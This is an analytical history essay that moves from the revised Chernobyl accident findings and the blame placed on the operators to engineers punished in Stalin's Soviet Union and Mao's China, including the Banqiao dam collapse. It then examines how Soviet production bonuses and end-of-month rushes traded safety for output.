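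Many scientists below the level of the managers helped Shteynberg with his report. He told Nuclear Engineering International that specialists from the Ministry of Medium Machine Building had done most of the critical research behind it, some at his request. Kurchatov Institute employees also contributed. Fyodor Mitenkov's design bureau calculated that the main pumps had run steadily until the power surge, which ruled out the pump failure that Yemelyanov had proposed. Boris Dubovsky, a veteran of the ministry's early reactors, reviewed the work with colleagues at the physics institute in Obninsk. Armen Abagyan, who directed the power ministry's institute for nuclear plant operation, helped with almost every part of the inquiry.

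Georgy Kopchinsky, who headed the government's atomic energy department, also discreetly protected Shteynberg. He could not formally support an inquiry that contradicted the state's position abroad, so he asked managers not to obstruct it. Without the personal help of a sympathetic judge and a sympathetic official, the regulator would have had no reliable way to obtain evidence from the organizations it supervised.

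### Which charges survived

The table compares the main accusations of 1986 with the verdicts in INSAG-7, the revised report that INSAG published in 1992. A trip is an automatic shutdown, and the steam drums are vessels that separate steam from water.

| Charge in 1986 | INSAG's verdict in 1992 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though one should have | Fell |
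| Staff switched off the emergency core cooling | The chief engineer had authorized it, and it did not affect the accident. Leaving it off for about 11 hours at half power showed a poor safety culture | Fell as a violation, but the criticism stood |
| Staff disabled the trip that stops the reactor when both turbines stop | Procedures required this at low power, and the trip might only have destroyed the reactor sooner | Fell |
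| Staff disabled the trip for low water in the steam drums | They did not disable it. They left it at the wrong setting, and a backup still worked | Fell, apart from a technical violation |
| Staff let the reactivity margin fall too low | They did, and the danger was much greater than INSAG had understood in 1986 | Stood, for new reasons |
| Staff ran the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 | They changed the test on the spot, with the reactor in a highly unstable state | Stood |

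The clearest sign that Soviet experts misled the IAEA is the charge that the operators broke a rule against running the reactor below 700 megawatts. On 3 July, Shcherbina told the Politburo that this limit was "now" in force, as one of the measures taken after the accident. About two months later, in the week after the Vienna meeting, Soviet experts told INSAG that normal procedures had already forbidden operation below that level. Some of them may have been mistaken, but the government commission knew the rule was new.

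Shteynberg's commission was sometimes harder on the staff than INSAG was. It counted disconnecting the emergency cooling as a violation of the operating procedures, though it agreed that this made no difference to the accident.

INSAG wrote that the crew "did not stop and think" when they could not restore power to 700 megawatts. They improvised instead, and INSAG called their unapproved changes to the test the most reprehensible of their actions. It also argued that the crew had withdrawn the control rods so far that they would have compromised the emergency protection even if the rods had been sound, because an absorber at the edge of the core takes time to have any effect.

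### Dyatlov's objections

Dyatlov left prison in October 1990 because of his health. In a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, he accused INSAG of defending its first report at the operators' expense. He had an obvious personal interest, but he had also been in the control room and knew the reactor well.

He said the figure of 700 megawatts had no safety meaning. He had chosen it himself when he expected to also test some large steam valves, which would have needed more power. After the unplanned drop in power, he settled for 200 megawatts because it was enough for the test and the regulations allowed it. He denied that the crew had been unable to go higher.

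He accepted responsibility for the fall in the reactivity margin from 15 rods to 8 but tried to show that it had little influence on the void effect. By a published estimate, a change of 25 rods altered that effect by 0.5 percent in reactivity, so a shortfall of 7 rods would have added 0.14 percent to an existing effect of 2.5 to 3 percent. In his view, the designers had created almost all of the danger.

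Dyatlov's main complaint was about INSAG's account of the emergency button. INSAG had written that the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", which seemed to imply that power was already rising out of control when the operator pressed the button. Dyatlov replied that the control room was calm, that no commission had ever found an earlier surge, and that the shutdown itself destroyed the reactor. He asked how operators were supposed to compensate for design errors they did not know about.

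INSAG had answered part of Dyatlov's argument in advance. In its 1992 report, it considered the claim that running at 200 megawatts was acceptable because no rule forbade it. It replied that a crew should stop when a test can no longer go as planned, and should then follow a prepared procedure for evaluating any change. That duty is meant to protect people from hazards they have not foreseen, so it does not depend on knowing about a particular defect. Dyatlov's article does not really answer this point.

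His arithmetic is also incomplete, because it covers the void effect but omits the shutdown system. The fall from 15 rods to 8 had made that system speed up the reaction instead of weakly slowing it. But he was largely right about blame. The crew deserved criticism for improvising the test, but only the designers knew about this danger.

### What blaming the operators protected

The reactor's designers and the ministry had a great deal to lose if the accident was blamed on the RBMK design. Every reactor of that design would be suspect, along with the institutes that produced it and the officials who approved it. RBMKs generated about half of the Soviet Union's nuclear electricity in 1986, and 21 large ones were still running or under construction. If the accident was instead blamed on a few people at one plant, the state could put them on trial and leave the technology alone.

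The accusation against the operators followed from how the accusers thought about safety, so it was not purely cynical. Several years after the accident, representatives of the Kurchatov Institute admitted that long experience with military reactors had taught them to rely on correct operating instructions. If instructions are the main safeguard, almost any accident will look like an operator's failure to follow them.

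Blaming the operators risks leaving crews elsewhere to work with the same reactor fault. Psychologists who studied Chernobyl's personnel found them no better or worse than those at other Soviet nuclear plants, so punishing or replacing them would not have made other reactors safer. Shteynberg's commission also described how a crew could have reached much the same state without breaking a rule. After an automatic reduction from full power, the reactivity margin could fall below 15 rods within about an hour, and any further attempt to shut the reactor down might have caused a similar explosion.

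By July 1986, however, the Soviet government had ordered the other RBMK plants to keep more rods in the core, add fixed absorbers and use more highly enriched fuel. Shcherbina acknowledged that these changes would make the reactors less economical. He also proposed ending construction of new RBMKs once six unfinished units were complete. According to the IAEA, Soviet authorities had reported by 1992 that they had replaced the rods, cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and installed a separate fast shutdown system that worked in under 2.5 seconds.

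These repairs show that a false public explanation does not always prevent a technical remedy. Leaders who controlled both the reactors and the news could fix the reactors while misleading the public about the accident. They may have acted because the explosion was too large to ignore. The same organizations had not modified the rods after the 1983 tests, when the only pressure on them was a private warning.

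Secrecy made the repairs harder for outsiders to judge. As late as 1991, Shteynberg's commission complained that no Soviet scientific organization had published a thorough, well-supported account of the accident. INSAG's 1992 report described most of the modifications with phrases such as "INSAG has been told", because INSAG was relying on Soviet statements. Muellner found that much of the later literature still repeated the false account that blamed the operators, partly because influential bodies such as the American nuclear regulator had finished their studies before the correction appeared.

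The repairs also helped to discredit the official story. Shteynberg, who had managed the restart of Chernobyl's surviving reactors, could see that engineers were changing the control rods, the fuel and the shutdown system at every RBMK in the country. Those changes made little sense if the staff of Unit 4 had been the only cause of the accident.

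## What happened to engineers who warned under Stalin and Mao

By the time Shteynberg reopened the Chernobyl case in 1989, a Soviet engineer who contradicted the government mostly risked his career. Under Stalin, he would have risked his life. An engineer who did the same in China under Mao Zedong risked losing his post and spending years at manual labour. The best-known cases from those two periods show how severe the punishment could be, but in several of them it is hard to tell whether the authorities were punishing a warning or something else.

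### The choice to warn

An engineer has reason to warn when the harm a warning would prevent, multiplied by the chance that people will listen, outweighs the expected punishment. The harm usually falls on strangers and the punishment on the engineer and his family, so his decision also depends on how much he cares about the strangers.

A long hierarchy discourages warnings because any official along the way can stop them. Suppose a warning must go through five officials, each of whom passes it on with probability 0.8. It reaches the top with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the engineer has reason to speak only if he values the averted harm at more than three times the expected punishment. If he also has a second, independent channel that is equally good, at least one warning gets through with probability 1 − (1 − 0.33)², or about 0.55, and the threshold falls to about 1.8 times the expected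 punishment.

These numbers are assumed, and real channels are rarely independent. Where one party controls both channels, the second may add nothing. Each official who receives a warning also faces a choice like the engineer's, because a superior can punish him for passing on bad news. If fear lowers the probability that each official passes the warning on from 0.8 to 0.6, the chance that it reaches the top falls to about 0.08.

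Staying silent could also be dangerous for an engineer. Soviet law under Stalin made it a crime to undermine a state enterprise for counter-revolutionary purposes, an offense called wrecking, and from 1927 the law also punished deliberately careless performance of one's duties. Prosecutors stretched both charges to fit ordinary failures, so an engineer could go to prison for an accident he had not prevented. This gave him a reason to warn about large dangers but also to hide small failures, since a written record of one could become evidence against him.

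### Soviet engineers on trial

Peter Palchinsky was a mining engineer who advised the ports of Amsterdam, London and Hamburg before the Russian Revolution. The historian Loren Graham told his story in *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer* (1993). *Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, describes Palchinsky's central idea as the "human element". He thought that nobody could judge an engineering project without looking at the workers' training, the managers' motives and the conditions in which families lived.

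He had been in trouble for this before. In 1901 the tsarist government sent him to Ukraine to find out why coal production was falling, and he reported that miners lived four families to a house with earthen floors. When he tried to publish his findings in a mining journal, the government exiled him to Siberia. He served in the Provisional Government of 1917, and the Bolsheviks jailed him when they took power. They spared him after a friend wrote to Lenin that his talents would be useful.

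In the 1920s Palchinsky criticized the government's preference for enormous projects run from Moscow with little regard for local conditions. Graham tested his ideas on three of them:

- the steel mill at Magnitogorsk, then the largest in the world, which planners put in a region with no coal and no access by water
- the hydroelectric dam on the Dnieper, also the largest of its kind, in a thinly populated area that was rich in coal
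- the canal from Leningrad to the White Sea, which was too shallow for ocean-going ships

He could not have warned about the canal, since digging began in 1931, after his death, but it illustrates his principles. Graham also described how managers of such projects put peasants with little schooling into industrial jobs they were not qualified for, and cut corners to meet impossible schedules. According to memoirs of the period, this led to shoddy work and many accidents.

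The police arrested Palchinsky in 1928, accused him of plotting to overthrow the government and restore capitalism, and executed him in May 1929 without a public trial.

Other engineers stood trial in public. In May 1928 a Moscow court began trying 53 engineers and managers from the coal town of Shakhty, whom prosecutors accused of sabotage for the mines' former owners. The judges sent 34 of them to prison and sentenced 11 to death, though the government commuted about half of the death sentences. At the Industrial Party trial of November and December 1930, prosecutors charged senior engineers and economists with belonging to a secret party that was preparing a coup. They named Palchinsky, who had been dead for 18 months, as its former leader. Historians think the police invented the party.

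The case of Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, is from a different period and of a different kind. He worked at a state institute for rocket research in Moscow. Colleagues named him under interrogation, and in 1938, at the height of Stalin's mass arrests, the police seized him and charged him with sabotaging the institute's work. They had already shot one of those colleagues, the rocket designer Georgy Langemak, that January. Korolev spent several months in the Kolyma labour camps and then worked as a prisoner in police-run design bureaus until 1944.

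Korolev's arrest shows how the Soviet police could turn slow progress or a failed test into a crime. An engineer who drew that lesson would have been careful about what he wrote in a test report. But the arrest is poor evidence that the state punished objectors, because Korolev had not warned anyone.

### Huang Wanli and the Sanmenxia dam

The best-known objector in China was Huang Wanli, a hydrologist who taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing and had trained at Cornell and the University of Illinois. He opposed the Sanmenxia dam, the first big dam on the Yellow River.

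The new government was strongly committed to taming the Yellow River. Shang (1998), in *A Lamentation for the Yellow River*, records that Communist officials received a preliminary plan for it in August 1949, weeks before they founded the People's Republic. Wang Huayun, who helped write the plan, later became director of the commission that advised the water ministry on the river. Soviet engineers designed the dam, and construction began in 1957.

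Huang argued that the reservoir would fill with silt, which would raise the riverbed upstream and cause floods in Shaanxi province. The Yellow River carries an enormous quantity of silt, and a river drops its silt when it slows down. Huang opposed the project at a meeting of experts in 1957. When he lost the argument, he asked the builders at least to leave the openings at the base of the dam unsealed so that operators could flush the silt through, but the builders sealed them.

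Silt began to fill the reservoir soon after the dam opened in 1960, and the riverbed rose upstream. Engineers spent years rebuilding the dam to let the silt out, and reopened some of the sealed outlets. The power station's final capacity was 400 megawatts, about a third of the original plan.

The authorities labelled Huang a "rightist" in 1957, barred him from teaching and sent him to do manual labour. They did not clear his name until 1980. The immediate pretext was a short story he had published in a university newspaper, in which he mocked shoddy road-building in Beijing and the people who praised everything the government did. The party's national newspaper reprinted it as an example of hostile opinion. Huang might have been labelled a rightist even if he had never mentioned the dam.

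### Chen Xing and the policy of storing water

The link between warning and punishment is clearer in the case of Chen Xing, a hydrologist in Henan province. In the early 1950s the government built two large dams in southern Henan, Banqiao and Shimantan, to control floods in the Huai River basin. The results encouraged the party to build many more. According to China Unofficial Archives, an online collection that draws here on the journalist Qian Gang, vice-premier Tan Zhenlin visited Henan in 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial and agricultural growth. Tan praised a scheme in the hills that put water storage first, and said officials should extend it to the plains. Chen objected at once that this would badly damage the water system on flat land.

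He argued that reservoirs took money and labour away from dredging rivers, repairing dikes and keeping land empty to receive floodwater. They would also raise the water table and ruin fields with waterlogging and salt. If a dam broke, the water would have nowhere to go. Officials in one prefecture of Henan nonetheless built more than 100 reservoirs between 1957 and 1959.

Chen had also designed the dam at Suya Lake, then the largest reservoir project in Asia. According to a Human Rights Watch history of the Henan dams, compiled from Chinese publications and an unpublished investigation, a deputy head of the provincial water department called his design "too conservative" and cut the number of sluice gates from twelve to five. At Bantai, on the provincial border, officials reduced the number of openings for releasing floodwater from nine to five in two stages. When Chen criticized these policies,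 party officials denounced him as a "right-wing opportunist" and removed him from his job.

The dispute that Human Rights Watch describes, over the cut from twelve gates to five, concerned the Suya Lake dam. Some popular accounts mistakenly place the cut at Banqiao, perhaps because Banqiao also had five sluice gates. The Suya Lake dam survived the 1975 storm thanks to repairs that workers had finished eight days earlier.

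### The storm of August 1975

Builders finished the Banqiao dam in 1952 with help from Soviet advisers, and cracks soon appeared in the dam and its gates. In 1955 and 1956 builders repaired the dam and raised it to Soviet specifications, and people began to call it the "iron dam". Its designers had planned for a once-in-1,000-years flood, which they associated with about 530 millimetres of rain in three days. Officials later authorized the operators to hold 32 million cubic metres more water than the design allowed.

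A typhoon reached southern Henan on 5 August 1975 and stalled there. Lynch (2025), in *Understanding Human Factors that Contributed to the Banqiao and Shimantan Dam Failures*, puts the rainfall at 45 percent of a typical year's total in only a few days. The dam failed over the next three nights:

- **5 August.** Nearly 450 millimetres of rain fell in ten hours, about 40 percent above the previous record. Operators opened the sluice gates at Banqiao but found them partly blocked with silt.
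- **6 August.** A second downpour lasted 16 hours. The reservoir rose more than two metres above its safe level, and the telephone lines failed.
- **7 August.** Officials in Zhumadian, the nearest city, met at 7 p.m. to discuss which dams were in danger. They did not discuss Banqiao, because they believed it could not collapse.
- **8 August.** The dam gave way at about 00:40 while workers stood waist-deep in water on top of it, trying to repair the crest. Some 600 million cubic metres of water ran down the valley at nearly 50 kilometres an hour.

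Shimantan and 60 other dams in the province also collapsed. Officials had ordered an evacuation only in the area immediately around Banqiao, and in one community farther downstream nearly 1,000 of 1,700 people died. Henan's leaders were away in Luoyang dealing with factional disputes and, according to China Unofficial Archives, learned of the collapse almost a day late.

Five days after the collapse, the government sent Chen in a helicopter with a vice-premier to inspect the damage. He told the country's leaders that the only way to drain the flood was to blow up several of the surviving structures, including the Bantai gates, which officials had narrowed. The structures were dynamited two days later. On 17 August, more than a million people were still trapped by water.

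Chen's advice probably would not have saved Banqiao. The storm was about a once-in-2,000-years event by Chinese estimates, and it far exceeded what the dam was designed to withstand. Hydrologists in the 1950s had only short rainfall records, in China and elsewhere, and a free press would not have changed that. The stronger case against the storage policy concerns the aftermath. As Chen had predicted almost exactly, neglected rivers and built-over floodplains kept the water on the land for weeks, and disease and hunger followed.

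### The death toll and the silence

Estimates of the deaths from the Banqiao Dam collapse differ by a factor of almost nine. They come mainly from Human Rights Watch's history, with a later figure from The Economic Observer's *The Forgotten Legacy of the Banqiao Dam Collapse*.

| Published | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1989 | Almost 30,000 to nearly 100,000 | Chinese hydropower books and journals with a very small readership |
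| 1987 | About 230,000 | Eight members of the government's highest advisory body |
| 1989 | 85,600 | First volume of a study by the water ministry |
| 1992 | 26,000 | Second volume of the same study |
| 2013 | 171,000 | The Economic Observer |

The ministry's retraction is suspicious. A footnote in the second volume called the earlier figure an error without explanation, and the book came out shortly before China's legislature voted on the Three Gorges dam. The estimate of 230,000 also has problems. It came from eight leading experts who probably had access to internal reports, but they were campaigning against Three Gorges and gave no breakdown. Human Rights Watch suggests that the 85,600 drowned within hours and that about 145,000 more died later of disease and famine. That second number is just the difference between the two estimates. Adding it to the official 26,000 gives exactly the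 2013 figure of 171,000, which may therefore combine two counts that contradict each other.

The current official figure is about 30 percent of the true number of drownings if 85,600 people drowned, and about 11 percent of the total death toll if 230,000 people died in all.

The Chinese press did not mention the collapse at the time. The *Henan Daily* praised soldiers and villagers for saving other dams nearby but did not name Banqiao or Shimantan. A water authority wrote an internal report in 1979 but never published it. The news blackout lasted about a decade, and the ministry printed only 1,500 copies of its 1989 volume. Officials did not lift the restrictions on casualty figures until a seminar in Beijing in 2005, 30 years after the collapse, according to The World of Chinese's *Dam in Distress* (2019).

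Dam engineers were told more than the public. Within months the water minister, Qian Zhengying, addressed a national conference on dam safety and accepted principal responsibility. A journalist writing as Yi Si, whose unpublished investigation Human Rights Watch used, complained that she never explained why officials had rejected Chen's ideas or purged him. By taking the blame in general terms, she spared everyone an inquiry into particular decisions. Yi Si believed that, as a result, the government kept favouring dams over drainage for at least another decade.

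### Experts whom rulers needed

Some specialists who objected came to little harm, usually because the state could not easily replace them. In 1945 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin to complain about Lavrenty Beria, the police chief who also ran the atomic bomb project, and asked to leave the project. Stalin released him. Kapitsa lost the directorship of his institute the next year but was never arrested. In 1949 Soviet officials dropped plans for a conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois ideas. Physicists later said that the leaders of the bomb project had told Beria they could not build the weapon without those theories, though this account may be embellished. Geneticists were not needed to build a weapon, and the most eminent of them, Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison in 1943.

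Being useful did not always save an engineer from arrest, but it could shorten the punishment. Leonid Ramzin, the chief defendant at the Industrial Party trial, escaped execution, designed boilers in custody and won a Stalin Prize in 1943. Chen also returned to work after being purged, because Henan needed someone who understood its rivers.

A more ordinary example is the Liujiaxia hydroelectric station on the upper Yellow River, which Chinese engineers began in the 1950s and completed in the 1970s. In *刘家峡水电站工程建设的若干历史反思*, a historical study of the project, Zhang (2013) found that Chinese experts held to their technical views when they disagreed with Soviet advisers, and influenced the decisions, during the same campaign against "rightists" that ruined Huang. Zhang credits the water authorities, who allowed a fairly relaxed debate on technical questions. So a ministry's leaders could protect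 its engineers even during such a campaign. It was also much safer for the Liujiaxia engineers to contradict foreign consultants than it would have been to contradict a vice-premier's slogan.

### Warnings and politics

Most of the famous victims gave the authorities some reason for suspicion besides their engineering. Palchinsky had served in the government that the Bolsheviks overthrew, and he resisted party control of the organizations he belonged to. He also wanted political influence for his profession. Saint-Andre's *Revolt of the Engineers, Part III* quotes a passage from Graham's book in which Palchinsky argues that engineers should stop merely solving the problems they are given and help decide where and how the economy develops. Stalin could have seen him as a rival even if Soviet dams had had no flaws. The Shakhty defendants were mostly specialists trained before the revolution,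 and their trial let the government blame them for problems in the mines. Chen is the clearest case of an engineer who lost his post over technical advice.

A technical objection could also become a political one. Once a party leader had turned "store water first" into a slogan, an engineer who asked for more sluice gates was disagreeing with the party. Even if he was completely loyal and his calculation was correct, he could still fit the official definition of a "right-wing opportunist". NASA managers also overruled engineers who proved right, but those engineers did not risk being sent to a labour camp.

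The famous cases probably overstate the average risk of objecting. Historians remember Huang and Chen because officials punished them and they turned out to be right. Historians are less likely to notice an engineer whose chief quietly accepted his advice, because no disaster followed, or one whose chief ignored him, because he left perhaps only a memo. To estimate the real risk, a researcher would need a list of every objection engineers raised in one ministry over a period of years and what happened to each engineer.

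An engineer in 1931 had only newspaper reports of the trials of engineers from which to guess his own risk. The Christian Science Monitor reports Graham's view that the trials and Palchinsky's death pushed the whole profession into extreme specialization, as engineers tried to avoid anything resembling public policy. Decades later, Graham met a Soviet woman whose degree was in ball bearings for paper mills. Central planners wanted narrow specialists for their own reasons, so fear may explain only part of this. An engineer with that training could do her own job well and still be unable to recognize that the mill was dangerous.

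## Production targets and last-minute rushes in Soviet industry

Soviet managers had to choose between stopping a machine for repairs and meeting the month's output target, and their pay depended on the target. They faced this choice far more often than the decision whether to contradict a minister, which few ever had to make.

### How managers earned their bonuses

The Politburo set broad priorities, planners turned them into quotas, and ministries divided the quotas among factories. Most industrial quotas were set in rubles, so a factory met its plan by producing goods worth a certain amount at fixed prices. Much of what historians know about the managers' side comes from interviews with emigrants, including those that the American economist Joseph Berliner used in a 1957 book. According to Berliner's figures, cited in *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010), a director who fell one percentage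 point short of the monthly plan lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary. The encyclopedia article *Ratchet Effect* gives the bonus as 40 to 60 percent.

A manager who fell just short of the plan got no bonus. In his lecture notes, Grigoriadis calls this the "Micawber" effect, after the Dickens character for whom a few pence separated happiness from misery. Output above the plan earned only a little more than the basic bonus. The rest of the management team shared in the bonuses, so a director who stopped production for a safety check might also cost his deputies theirs. Harrison found that almost everything a manager wanted, including promotion and autonomy, depended on fulfilling the plan. Safety affected a manager's pay mainly when an accident interrupted production.

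Soviet planners based each new target on the last result, so a firm that had a very good year faced a harder target the next. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Firms usually respond by producing less than they could to avoid harder targets later, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole describe. In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton modeled the Soviet bonus scheme and found that it typically, but not always, kept output below capacity.

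The ratchet's effect on safety is ambiguous. A director with hidden capacity had time to stop for repairs and could still meet his plan. But planners knew that managers hid capacity and typically set targets that were high for the resources a factory received. A factory with no reserve had to make up any lost day before the end of the month.

A director could also hide a shortfall by falsifying reports. Berliner's informants said that managers rarely invented output but often "borrowed" it from the next month. Fictional additions to a plan report, which Soviet managers called *pripiski*, were a crime. Local party officials often helped conceal them because they too had to report that the factories under them had met their plans. Employees who exposed the fraud usually suffered retaliation. False reports may have prevented some accidents, because a manager who could invent the last 1 percent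 did not have to rush to produce it.

### The last ten days of the month

Storming was the rush to meet a plan target in the last days of the month, quarter or year. According to *Soviet Defense Industry*, an account on GlobalSecurity.org, managers sent office staff to the production line and often ran two shifts, seven days a week. A typical factory might produce 80 percent of its monthly quota in the last ten days, which in a 30-day month is eight times as much per day as before the rush.

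Work was slow early in the month partly because supplies had not arrived. If a supplier finished most of its month's work after the 20th, its customers got their parts at the end of the month or the start of the next. They then had to storm as well, which delayed deliveries to their own customers. Even a well-run factory could therefore have an idle first week and a frantic last one.

Storming was bad for maintenance at both the start and end of the month. The quiet early weeks suited repairs, but spare parts, like other supplies, could arrive late. During the final rush, the machines ran hardest and the workers were most tired, but stopping for an hour also lost the most output.

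### Why effort moves to what is measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed the standard model of this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simple version, a manager divides his effort between output, *t*₁, and safety, *t*₂. His pay is

*w* = *β* + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂

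where *β* is a fixed salary, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the measured results of each task, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the rewards for them. The measurements include some luck, but on average they rise one for one with effort. Effort is equally tiring in either task, so its cost to the manager depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂.

If the manager moves one unit of effort from safety to output, his expected pay changes by *α*₁ − *α*₂ and his work is no harder. When nobody can measure safety, *α*₂ is zero. Any reward for output then gives him a reason to move all his effort there. A larger bonus makes him work harder, but none of the extra work goes to safety. If the plant is worth little without some safety work, and the manager will do a reasonable day's work without a bonus, the employer does best to set *α*₁ to zero as well and pay a fixed salary.

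Real managers also care about their workers and fear prison, so they do not drop safety altogether. Still, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for the same person's time.

Another remedy is to give the two tasks to different people, such as a production manager on a bonus and a maintenance chief or inspector on a fixed salary. The Soviet system instead gave both to the factory director. Under the principle of unified personal leadership, he was responsible for everything that happened in the factory, and his bonus depended on output.

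The same distortion can use up productive assets. In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, began a campaign to match American meat consumption, and Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised enormous deliveries. According to Harrison, the province met its first targets partly by slaughtering livestock on a huge scale, including horses, and by counting some deliveries more than once. The scandal became public in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. A factory that runs its machines without maintenance uses up its capital in much the same way, though worn machinery is harder to notice than missing livestock.

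Firms in market economies create the same incentive when they pay managers to hit quarterly targets, and most of Holmström and Milgrom's examples come from American business. The distortion is probably smaller where customers can buy elsewhere and injured people can sue, because poor quality then costs the firm money.

### A worked example

Suppose a director earns 300 rubles a month and gets a 120-ruble bonus if his factory meets its plan. Near the end of the month, he sees that the factory will reach only 98 percent of plan if it stops for a scheduled safety check. Skipping the check would bring it to 100 percent but raise the chance of a serious accident by 1 in 1,000. If an accident happened, he would lose his post, which he values at five years' salary, or 18,000 rubles. The accident would cost the economy 5 million rubles, while the extra output is worth 1,000 rubles.

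| | Gain from skipping the check | Expected loss | Skipping pays if the added risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 120 rubles | 18 rubles | 1 in 150 |
| Economy | 1,000 rubles | 5,000 rubles | 1 in 5,000 |

The director skips the check, although the economy loses five times what it gains. Skipping it is in his interest but not the economy's whenever the added risk is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 150.

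A bonus that depends on the last 2 percent of the plan creates a much stronger temptation to skip the check than one that pays the same total evenly. If the factory were at 90 percent of plan, two more points would earn the director nothing, so he would have no financial reason to skip the check. If he instead received 1.2 rubles for each percentage point of output, skipping the check would gain him 2.4 rubles against an expected loss of 18.

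A director who took this risk every month for ten years would still have about an 89 percent chance of avoiding an accident, so he and his superiors could easily conclude that the check was unnecessary. This is how normalization of deviance begins. The figures are invented, except for the size of the bonus relative to salary, which falls within both published ranges.

### Thin evidence on accidents

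The direct way to test whether storming caused accidents would be to compare injuries or defects in the first and last ten days of the month. Such Soviet figures are hard to find, and historians don't seem to have a good series in general use. The comparison would also need to adjust for output, because a factory that produces 80 percent of its output in the last ten days could have 80 percent of its injuries then without being any more dangerous per unit produced.

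The indirect evidence for a link between rushes and accidents is mostly about product quality. Soviet goods carried their date of manufacture, and according to *Soviet Defense Industry*, shoppers tried to avoid anything made after the 20th of the month. This is good evidence that consumers believed, from experience, that goods made late in the month were worse. Similarly, the Soviet economist Grigas (1964) argued in *Tarybų Lietuvos odinės avalynės įmonių gamybos ritmingumo analizė*, a study of Lithuanian shoe factories, that steady production makes it easier to follow technical procedures exactly and to improve quality. Workers who rush production may well rush safety checks too, but neither source measured this. The case for a link therefore rests mainly on the incentives and on the histories of particular plants.

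### Building Chernobyl to a deadline

Chernobyl's builders missed deadlines in 1974 and 1975 for finishing the first reactor, then promised it for December 1976. According to LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026), an article based on KGB files in Ukraine, KGB agents reported that the last date was impossible, but the Soviet energy minister, Pyotr Neporozhny, demanded a launch "at any cost". The reactor started in September 1977. The article makes mistakes about reactor technology, so it is less reliable about the plant than about what the files contain.

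Shortages affected quality as well as schedules. In February 1976 a factory in Kurakhove sent the plant defective pipes for its water supply system. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, passed them to the assembly workshop when he should have sent them back. The KGB told the regional party committee, but bad pipes kept arriving. The files contain no explanation for his decision, though returning the pipes would have meant waiting for new ones.

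The most detailed account of the construction faults is a secret letter to the party's Central Committee from Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB. The KGB (1979) sent it on 21 February, while the second reactor unit was under construction, and warned that the violations "could lead to mishaps and accidents". Andropov reported that:

- pillars in the generator room stood up to 100 millimetres out of line, and wall panels up to 150
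- a deputy head of construction, V. T. Gora, had ordered workers to fill in the foundation over damaged waterproofing, which could let groundwater into the station and contaminate the surroundings
- interruptions in pouring the heavy concrete had left gaps and layers in the foundation
- 170 people had suffered work injuries in the first nine months of 1978, because managers had not properly monitored safety equipment

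The injured workers lost 3,366 working days, an average of almost 20 each. An average this high suggests that managers may have left out many minor injuries.

The buried waterproofing fits the multitask model well. Everyone could see whether the foundation was finished, but nobody could easily check the waterproofing once it was underground. But Andropov did not blame the schedule, and ordinary carelessness could have produced the same faults. These faults did not cause the 1986 explosion, which happened in a different unit and began in the reactor core.

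The Central Committee gave the letter some attention. The Wilson Center's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) gives the title, but not the text, of a report on the same subject by the head of the committee's machine-building department, dated 23 March 1979. According to LB.ua, the head of the Ukrainian KGB told the republic's party leaders in another 1979 report that nobody had ever repaired the waterproofing, and the Ukrainian party chief responded by proposing an additional commission.

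The KGB gave the party information that did not depend on the plant's managers. But the officials who received its reports also wanted the reactors finished on time. The IAEA's advisers later described the nuclear regulator as similarly "unable to counter pressures for production".

### Unit 4 and its missing test

The test that staff were running on the night of the 1986 Chernobyl accident most clearly shows the link between the accident and a deadline. The test concerned turbine rundown, in which a turbine still spinning after a power failure runs the cooling pumps until the diesel generators start. The RBMK's chief designer proposed this method in 1976.

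In 1982, engineers at Chernobyl's third unit tested whether a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could power the reactor's pumps, but it could not supply suitable current for long enough. The Shteynberg commission wrote in the IAEA report that such tests should be among the checks done before a reactor starts commercial operation. Officials had accepted Unit 4 in December 1983 without one.

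The dates suggest that the work was rushed. According to Chornobyl NPP's own timeline, *Stages of a construction*, workers loaded the first fuel on 25 November 1983. They connected one turbine generator to the grid on 21 December and the other, number 8, on 30 December. The anti-nuclear group WISE reports that, according to the 1987 trial verdict, Bryukhanov signed a document on 31 December stating that all tests had been successful. Staff used generator 8 for the rundown test in 1986.

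According to WISE, thousands of employees would have missed bonuses of up to three months' salary if he had not signed before the new year. The group also cites the exiled Soviet scientist Zhores Medvedev, who wrote that Soviet managers commonly declared a project ready on the understanding that they would fix its problems later. The reactor reached full power in March 1984, more than three months ahead of schedule.

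The year-end deadline cannot fully explain why Unit 4 entered service without a rundown test. Chornobyl NPP states that other RBMK units did too, so designers and regulators seem to have tolerated the omission regardless of the date. A KGB note written after the explosion repeated a rumour that builders had finished Unit 4 early for a party congress, but the party held no congress between 1981 and early 1986.

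Chernobyl's staff did try to complete the work. They ran further tests in 1984 and 1985, but the voltage fell too quickly in the 1985 test, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The 1986 test was meant to try out an improved voltage regulator.

The delay probably made the test much more dangerous. In late 1983 Unit 4 still had fresh fuel and its extra absorbers, so boiling would not have sped up the reaction as it did in April 1986. A rundown test before commissioning could still have failed, but would have been much less likely to end in a runaway reaction.

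### The grid controller's request

On 25 April 1986, the staff at Chernobyl had already reduced the reactor to half power when, at 14:00, the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test because he needed the electricity. They waited until 23:10. WISE links the request to the April production plan, which had five days left to run. That would make it a case of end-of-month pressure, but the IAEA report mentions only the request, and a controller in any country might ask a power station to keep running on a busy Friday afternoon.

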